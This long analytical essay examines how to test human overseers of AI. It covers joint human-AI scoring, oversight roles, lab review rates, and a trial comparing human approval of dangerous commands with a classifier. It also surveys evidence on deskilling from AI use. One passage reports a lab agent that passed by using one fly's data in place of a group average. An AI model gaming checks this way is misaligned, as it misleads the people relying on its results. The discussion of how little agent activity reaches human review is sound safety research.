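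The second result is a problem for anyone who wants to test oversight with AI allowed, because the natural exercise is to find the errors in a draft. A candidate can paste the draft and the source into the AI and score full marks. At work, using a second AI this way would be a sensible way to catch those errors. But the company could then automate the check, so the test should concentrate on faults that the automated check misses.

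Of the 16 questions in the first version of the test, ten seemed safe against a candidate who copies the AI's answer. Only three stayed safe against every low-effort strategy Peh and colleagues devised. They then added other defences, such as information that arrives halfway through a task. When they graded 155 copied answers under new marking rules, one reached the passing standard and 85 met the lower standard for basic work.

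No people took part in these simulations. Peh and colleagues had also revised the questions against the same model until the questions passed, which makes the results look better than fresh questions would. The floors must be re-estimated whenever the model changes. Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test commercially.

Their test would need changes before it could measure oversight. It is designed to exclude knowledge of the job by supplying every fact the task requires, but a doctor who oversees an AI needs to know things the AI failed to mention. It also fails anyone who doesn't use the AI, even though an overseer who finds the fault without it has done the job.

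Even this test has one part without AI, in which candidates answer short questions about the work they have submitted. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the work says or does, even if the work itself is wrong. The questions therefore measure whether candidates know what they submitted, separately from whether it was correct. In earlier research that Peh and colleagues cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

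### Scoring the pair

An examiner who has scores for the person, the AI and the two together still has to decide how much the person added. Di Santi and Florida, who also proposed the drift rate for unaided performance, offer two measures. Write Q_H for the person's score alone, Q_A for the AI's score alone and Q_HA for their score together. The *Cognitive Amplification Index* shows how far the pair beats the better of the two, and the *Dependency Ratio* compares the AI's score with the pair's:

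$$\text{CAI}^* = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)} \qquad D = \frac{Q_A}{Q_{HA}}$$

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, the AI 85%, and the two together 88%. The index is (0.88 − 0.85)/0.85 = 0.035, a gain of 3.5% over the AI alone. The ratio is 0.85/0.88 = 0.97, which Di Santi and Florida's rough guide classes as AI-dominated, with a risk that the doctor is delegating the thinking.

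But the ratio says little about the value of what the doctor does. In 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 150 mistakes and the pair makes 120, so the doctor's involvement prevents a fifth of the mistakes. If those 30 patients had dangerous infections, it may be the most valuable work in the hospital. With a better AI, the ratio becomes even less helpful:

| | Good AI | Excellent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
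| AI alone | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Together | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| Cognitive Amplification Index | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Dependency Ratio | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 cases, AI alone | 150 | 10 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 cases, together | 120 | 1 |
| Reduction in mistakes | 20% | 90% |

The doctor in the right-hand column prevents nine mistakes out of ten, yet looks more dependent and less useful on both measures. If the scores are shares of correct answers, the pair can't score above 1, so the ratio can't fall below the AI's own score. Any AI that is right more than 80% of the time will therefore get the "AI-dominated" label, even if the doctor corrects all its mistakes. Whenever the AI is better than the person, D equals 1/(1 + CAI*), so the second measure adds no information to the first.

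For oversight, it would be more useful to count corrections and new mistakes separately. The doctor in the first column might have corrected 60 of the AI's 150 mistakes (a hit rate of 40%) and spoiled 30 of its 850 correct answers (a false-alarm rate of 3.5%). These rates indicate two different problems, which can't be identified from the net gain of 30 alone.

### Roles, information and authority

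The pair described so far is one person and one AI. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually involves more people than that, and divide it into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, someone corrects individual outputs, as a radiologist does with an AI-written report. In *systemic oversight*, people such as developers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the AI. In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold several of these roles.

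Some failures are visible at only one level, whether the person, the tools or the organisation. If an AI slowly gets worse at reading scans from a new machine, each radiologist may see one odd result and dismiss it, while a safety officer with the figures for the whole hospital would notice at once. Testing the radiologists more rigorously won't show whether anyone checks those figures.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for describing who monitors what, with what information and what power to act. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave the work to the other.

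Tests of individuals could easily miss people checking less carefully because someone else is checking too. Suppose two recruiters each catch 70% of an AI's bad rejections when tested alone. If they work independently, together they should catch 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, together they catch 75%. The second recruiter then adds 5 percentage points to what one careful recruiter would catch, instead of 21. An employer would have to test the two together to detect this. The template can suggest where to look for such problems, but filling it in doesn't measure how many errors get through.

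*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, focuses on what AI agents let their users see and do. It lists four components of effective oversight: *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when it goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and did much less to help users know when to use them.

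One example comes from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the answer.

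Catching the shortcut took both the full record and enough training to know that using one fly was wrong. The case supports testing people's knowledge as well as the information they receive. But it comes from a laboratory that was evaluating agents, where people had time to look closely, so it doesn't show how often overseers miss such shortcuts in ordinary work.

Giving overseers the full record of what an AI system did isn't enough. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their steps would have meant reading 7,230 words.

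A joint test can show which of these shortages matters most if the testers change one condition at a time. Suppose a team catches 60% of planted flaws in normal conditions, 62% with twice as much time, and 85% when the display highlights the steps where the agent departed from its instructions. The company should fix the display before it trains anyone, but it would not have learned this from a test of individual skill.

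### What remains when the tool fails

Those who want to test people alone reply that a joint score, like any record of assisted work, can't show how people would cope if the tool failed.

Di Santi and Florida's Cognitive Amplification Index and Dependency Ratio can both miss a decline in the person's own skill. The index includes the person's unaided score only if it is higher than the AI's, and the ratio doesn't include it at all. If the doctor's unaided accuracy fell from 70% to 40% while the pair still scored 88%, neither measure would change. In one set of their simulations, agents who always used AI lost nearly all their skill but scored 0 on the index, higher than the −0.265 scored by agents who never used it. Di Santi and Florida add the drift rate to the framework because the other measures can't detect such a loss.

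Riedl and Weidmann's result also supports testing the person without the AI. If ability with AI and ability alone are only moderately related, a high joint score is weak evidence that someone could manage without the AI. Joint scores also go out of date faster, because a new version of the AI can change them overnight while the person's own ability stays the same.

Peh and colleagues ask programmers questions with the AI off. The answers show whether a programmer understands the change they just submitted, but not whether they could review the next one without help, which is harder.

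Supporters of joint testing can answer that an outage is one more condition to include, since the joint view doesn't require the AI to stay on. The nurse study had participants work without AI, and it needed that comparison to show that misleading advice made people perform worse.

The remaining disagreement is about what else to remove in a test. If a company stops all releases whenever its checker is down, its reviewers' ability to work without the checker matters little for outages, and the company should test whether releases really stop. If the reviewers are supposed to carry on by hand, the company needs to test them without the checker. But they would still have their debugger, records and each other during a real outage, so a realistic test would take away only what had failed.

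## The view that testing overseers gives false assurance

Sceptics argue that even a more realistic test could give false assurance, because a score describes only how people did on the items in the test. Managers, courts and the public may take it to cover everything the AI does, including work that nobody looks at and work that nobody on the staff could judge. If no human could oversee the system as it is used, a good score does harm by making the system look safe.

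Suppose a welfare office buys software that recommends whose payments to stop. In an exam that allows fifteen minutes per case, the office's caseworkers catch 85% of the bad recommendations. Their normal workload leaves them two minutes per case. The exam result is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many bad recommendations they catch at that pace, and the office can now show it to anyone who asks whether the software is safe.

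### Human oversight as a licence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring oversight can itself cause this harm. Government algorithms have caused many injustices, and legislators often respond by allowing an algorithm only if a person has some control over the final decision. The person's presence then makes the algorithm acceptable, but nobody has thoroughly examined whether people can do what these policies expect of them. If they can't, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves its faults in place, whereas an office without such a policy would at least have to defend the software itself.

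Green also argues that these policies shift blame away from the agencies and vendors responsible for the system. In the welfare office, managers chose the software and set the caseload, but the caseworker's name is on the decision. A test could make this worse, because after a family wrongly loses its income, the managers could point out that the caseworker had passed an exam in catching this kind of mistake.

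The argument depends on people being unable to oversee the algorithm, which a test could help establish. Green himself calls it vital to ensure that oversight provides the protection it promises. A sceptic can accept this and still distrust the test, because its value depends on what the office does when people fail. The test is a real check if the office would then stop using the software, but if it would lower the pass mark or repeat the exam until enough people passed, the test would be just another justification for using the software.

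### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a different argument, using the police as their main example. They distinguish narrow AI, built for one task, from general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, which will attempt any task someone can describe.

A narrow system might estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. An officer doesn't need to repeat the calculation, because the system has a known error rate and the officer's job is to add information it lacks, such as a recent change in the person's circumstances. A general-purpose system might instead write an analysis of a whole case, which is the officer's own job. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or work it out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins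 and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both the full savings of automation and meaningful human review.

A little arithmetic shows what the argument assumes. Let *c* be the time a full check takes, as a share of the time needed to do the task by hand, and let *r* be the share of outputs that people check. Ignoring the cost of the AI, the share of staff time saved is

$$1 - rc$$

If people check everything and each check takes as long as the task, there is no saving. Any saving has to come from checking less of the work or checking it faster.

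Checking is often somewhat faster than doing the work, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose an analyst needs 90 minutes to read a set of witness statements and 30 minutes to summarise them. If an AI's summary gives page references, the analyst might confirm every sentence in 20 minutes. But to check whether the summary omits anything important, the analyst has to read all the statements. *c* is therefore at least 90/120, or 0.75, so the AI saves at most a quarter of the analyst's time. "Incoherent" is too strong for this case, but the saving is much smaller than a police force would expect from a tool that writes the summary in seconds.

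Relins and Birks also give reasons to doubt some alternatives to full checks. The analyst can't rely on the AI's explanation of its reasoning, because studies they cite found that such explanations often don't reflect what determined the output. Well-argued prose isn't a guide to accuracy either, since in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, changes that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A police force can't easily reserve full checks for high-stakes work, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger.

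They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in police work. Their argument also gives anyone who does test overseers a reason to report the time allowed along with the score. The same analyst might catch 90% of errors in 90 minutes and 40% in ten minutes, and only the second figure is relevant to a force that bought the AI to save time.

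### How much AI activity people review

In the most automated workplaces, people see almost none of what the AI does. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity inside frontier AI companies gets dedicated human safety review.

They derive the figure for Anthropic from the company's own disclosures. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of transcripts, but these figures imply 50 to 100 million a week, of which people review between one in a million and one in two million. Anthropic published measurements of how well it oversees its agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A news report on that release, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives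 the same three disclosed figures.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent transcripts are escalated for review. This is also an inference, based on an account that OpenAI published in March 2026.

These shares are easy to misread because they count only dedicated safety review, and engineers see far more of the agents' work while using it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has said that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input. The 50 transcripts are also the ones that the automated system gives the highest priority, not a random selection. Another automated system checks actions before they happen, and IT之家 reports that that system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026.

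Even so, a high test score for reviewers does not mean that most dangerous behavior is caught, because reviewers may see only a small share of transcripts. Suppose agents do something dangerous in 1,000 transcripts in one week. If only 50 transcripts reach people, even perfect reviewers can catch at most 5% of the dangerous ones. The end-to-end detection measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose would reflect this limit, but the reviewers' test score would not.

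An incident can also produce more flags than reviewers can handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to get through them, although the company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Even a prompt review may not stop an agent quickly. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

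### Work beyond the reviewer's expertise

Adding reviewers would not help if none of them could judge the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about the equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time.

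A computer proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated rules, so people don't have to check the steps themselves. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A theorem about fluids, for example, might pass the checker but be irrelevant to the real problem because no fluid could meet its conditions. Spotting this takes expertise, but far less work than finding the proof. An examiner could test this skill by giving mathematicians formal statements, some with a condition subtly changed.

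Defenders of oversight are right that checking work often takes much less effort than producing it, at least where an independent check exists. But an easy check covers only what it was designed to cover. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use.

Much research has no such check. An AI agent might recommend that a laboratory drop one line of safety research and pursue another, based on hundreds of experiments that other agents designed. The laboratory may not learn for years whether the recommendation was a mistake. Anthropic warned in a February 2026 document, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

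To plant an error in work like this, an examiner has to know what the right answer would have been. The test will therefore contain mostly errors that people already understand. Let *s* be the share of real errors that are within the reviewers' understanding, *h* the share of those that they catch, and *u* the share of the others that they catch. The true detection rate is

$$sh + (1-s)u$$

The test measures only *h*. If *h* is 90%, *s* is 70% and *u* is 5%, reviewers catch 64.5% of all errors. If the AI improves and *s*, the share of its errors within their understanding, falls to 30%, they catch only 30.5%, although their test score is still 90%. Nobody can correct the score for *s* and *u* because nobody knows their real values.

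Planting a wider range of errors wouldn't help much here, because a reviewer who can't follow an argument can't tell a wrong step from a correct one that is too hard for them.

Formal proofs could partly solve this problem. An examiner could take a proof that a software proof checker accepts, break one step, and confirm that the checker now rejects it. Mathematicians would then review both versions, written out in ordinary language. This would produce known errors that the examiner might never have found unaided, and show at what difficulty reviewers stop being useful. But the method works only in fields that have a proof checker, where people are least needed to verify the steps.

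### What a sample can reveal

Reviewing a small share of the work can still be worthwhile, because a random sample can reveal how often something goes wrong without anyone reading the rest. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty and reviewers catch a share *h* of the faulty ones they see, the chance of catching at least one fault in *n* random outputs is

$$1 - (1 - hp)^n$$

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/(*hp*). The table assumes that reviewers catch 70% of the faults they see and review 50 outputs a week.

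| Share of outputs with a fault | Outputs to review | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 430 | about 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 43,000 | about 16 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.3 million | about 1,600 years |

Sampling works for common faults, particularly if the organisation can undo the damage. A welfare office that finds wrongly stopped payments in its sample can reopen similar cases. Sampling fails for rare disasters, such as an agent that copies confidential data to an outsider once in a million runs. For those, a company has to rely on monitors to select the transcripts people review, and reviewers then can't tell from that sample how often the monitors miss something. Spending part of the review time on randomly chosen transcripts would help a little.

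Testing the reviewers makes a sample more informative because it gives an estimate of *h*. But that estimate has to apply to the faults in question, so sampling doesn't solve the problem of work that reviewers don't understand.

### What a failed test can change

The sceptics' case is mainly about passed tests. A failed test can give an organisation the evidence it needs to stop relying on oversight that doesn't work. A trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an example. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many of its actions, and they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone didn't show that users were careless.

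Anthropic describes a planted-error test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

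The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers a week after publishing the results.

The trial is strong evidence that this kind of approval is a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about the classifier that replaced it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its agents to work longer without interruption. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users do. The published comparison omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so it can't show whether human approval or the classifier was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

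A welfare office whose caseworkers fail a test would find it harder to act on the result, because it may have no classifier to replace them with and could have to give up software it has already paid for. It could easily file the result and do nothing, much as American airports failed to report their threat image data for years. A failed test is most likely to lead to change when people outside the organisation can see the result and the organisation has another way to do the work.

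Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may do better at this than at approving single commands, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. But users can reject a plan because they dislike it, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

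## Whether working with AI weakens unaided ability

How often an employer should test overseers depends on how their ability changes. If a code reviewer who can work without AI this year will still be able to in ten years, one good test at the start of the job is nearly enough. If using AI erodes the skill, the result goes out of date and the employer has to repeat the test.

The evidence on whether extended use of AI degrades the abilities overseers need is mixed, partly because a low unaided score can have several causes. Mitchell and colleagues, however, treat the decline as established.

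### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* contrasts deskilling with *never-skilling*, in which a novice never becomes competent. Repeated tests can reveal deskilling, but they are much less useful for a novice who has worked with AI from the start. Someone who scores 40% unaided in both January and December has a drift rate of zero but still can't do the job. To detect never-skilling, an employer has to compare novices with a fixed standard or with people who learned without AI. The remedies probably differ too, since an expert may need only a refresher, while a novice needs full training.

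A person can also do worse without AI because they try less hard, which is easy to mistake for deskilling. This makes the best-known study in the field harder to interpret.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

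*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others because the centres were taking part in a larger trial. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

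Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

This study measures experienced people doing real work with the AI off, which is close to what an employer of overseers would want to know. But every centre got the AI, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the decline.

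The detection rate may have fallen because the patients changed. Suppose that half of the patients in the first period had adenomas. A rate of 28.4% would then mean that doctors found adenomas in 57% of those patients. If half of the patients in the second period also had adenomas, the later rate of 22.4% would mean that doctors now found them in only 45%. But the later rate could equally mean that doctors were just as good at finding adenomas and only 39% of the new patients had them. The statistical adjustment covers only differences that the centres recorded. There is reason to suspect others, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

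Busier doctors may also have hurried. Endoscopists do most of their searching while they withdraw the camera, and the study has no record of how long the withdrawals took.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. This result would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but it would also fit a decline in the doctors' skill that the AI only partly made up for.

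Five of the 19 endoscopists seem to account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, so the result depends heavily on a few doctors even though the study included 1,443 patients. The rate for these five, the only women in the group, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason for the doctor's sex to matter here. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

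Even if the doctors got worse, it isn't clear that they lost a skill. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not counting the early ones that the study left out, so their unaided practice fell by less than a fifth. It is hard to see how that could lower the detection rate of doctors with decades of experience by a fifth in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. Someone used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less thoroughly when no marker is coming.

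A drop in unaided performance would be just as bad for patients if it came from less effort rather than lost skill. But the cause matters a lot for testing, because an announced exam could miss a lapse in effort that is clear in the records of ordinary AI-free days.

### Replies and later colonoscopy studies

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

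One result in the Polish study fits this reading. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But these are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half, and nobody measured what the doctors were focusing on instead.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to this and other letters, described their study as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine. Yuichi Mori was still saying in June 2026 that more studies were needed to confirm it, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

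By then, Mori had also worked on the closest study to a replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

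| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After losing access to it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it.

This is the best evidence so far against lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it wouldn't show whether doctors had become worse at spotting them. The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

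The two studies also measured doctors at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI permanently, but less so for one whose AI breaks down unexpectedly, because doctors could perform badly in the first week even if their average over several months looked normal.

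According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. It found no decline in detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI, and doctors who started with high rates improved. The study team included developers of the AI, and the doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

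*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The patients may instead have differed, since the study matched them on recorded features and did not assign them at random. If so, the study's whole comparison between procedures with and without AI is less reliable.

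Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have produced the difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. None of the colonoscopy studies had a group of doctors who continued to work without AI over the same period. A staggered introduction like the one Gan and Gan propose, in which some teams get the tool later than others, would provide such a group.

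### Longer exposure among pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have, and several studies have tested how well they fly by hand in simulators. In the 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument.

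The study had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it can't show that they had once been better at these tasks. But the pattern fits wider research, including a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, which found that people lose unused skills faster when a task depends on thinking or accuracy than when it is physical. AI oversight is nearly all thinking, so the skills it requires are probably among those that fade faster without use.

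Two other studies linked manual flying performance to how much pilots had flown recently. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found this link when they gave airline pilots manual flying tasks in a simulator. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach to landing by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of how closely they kept to the correct path than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots.

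An employer should therefore not assume that a reviewer with twenty years' experience can still work unaided. But these results are more about practice than automation. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings because their flights are longer, so they would get less practice even without autopilot. Both studies compared different pilots at a single point in time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

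The clearest case of forgetting comes from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Lenharo describes. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A single case can't show how common this is, but ten years of almost never using a skill is a much better test of Bainbridge's argument than three months of using AI every other day.

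### Learning to program with AI

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study connected with Anthropic, did this with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

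The quiz had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code, and did not test writing code. The AI group averaged about 50% and the group without AI 67% (p = 0.010). The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognise them.

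The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished the second task, compared with 22 of the other 26 participants.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used it.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
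| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. So all of the harm from AI seems to come from the half of its users in the first three groups.

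The programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. To test whether people who ask for explanations learn as much as they would alone, researchers would have to assign people at random to use AI in these ways.

The programmers in this experiment failed to gain a new skill over about half an hour, rather than losing one they already had, and nobody checked whether they would have caught up after a month. They also had to think of questions to ask their chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which can do a task with hardly any input.

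In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by changing the recruitment platform and recording screens. An employer who simply asks staff to take a test at home without AI will probably get scores that are too high.

### Trying less after AI help

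Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran two experiments on fractions and one on reading. In the larger fractions experiment, they analysed 585 people who had first solved a few easy problems alone. Some then did 11 problems with GPT-5 available, and the others did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others (p = 0.019).

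The gap in the earlier fractions experiment was much wider, at 57% against 74%, but part of it was probably an artefact of the exclusion rule. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept weak ones who copied the AI's answers. The larger experiment avoided this by basing exclusions on the unaided problems at the start.

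As in the programming study, the harm was concentrated among people who took answers directly from the AI. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. All the groups had done similarly well at the start, which makes it less likely that the people who took answers were simply worse at fractions, although they may have cared less about the task.

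Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap probably arose because the people without AI had warmed up on 11 problems that the others had rushed through, and because some of the others had stopped trying. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, and those who had taken direct answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% for people who had never had AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short spell of AI use can lower unaided performance straight afterwards, but little evidence of what years of use do to a professional's skill. The same applies to the experiments on idea generation.

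Some evidence from school and university students covers longer periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of GPT-4 designed to tutor them reduced the harm.

### Why confidence is not a substitute

It would be much cheaper to ask overseers whether their skills are slipping. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Respondents remained confident that their answers to hard problems were right, but became less confident that they could prove it.

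The study didn't test whether respondents were losing the ability to check the AI's work. They could use ChatGPT on the four mathematical problems, so their scores reflect the person and the AI together. The study had no comparison group, and people joined and left between surveys, so a change in the average could come from different people answering. The reported fall in accuracy from the easiest problem to the hardest may also combine results from different surveys, because the figures of 95.2% and 81.0% fit a sample of 21 respondents, while the 47.8% for the hardest problem fits 23.

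The study does show that confidence can be far from performance. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their answer was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Falling confidence is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who becomes less sure of their ability to check code may be getting worse at it or may have just discovered how often they were wrong before.

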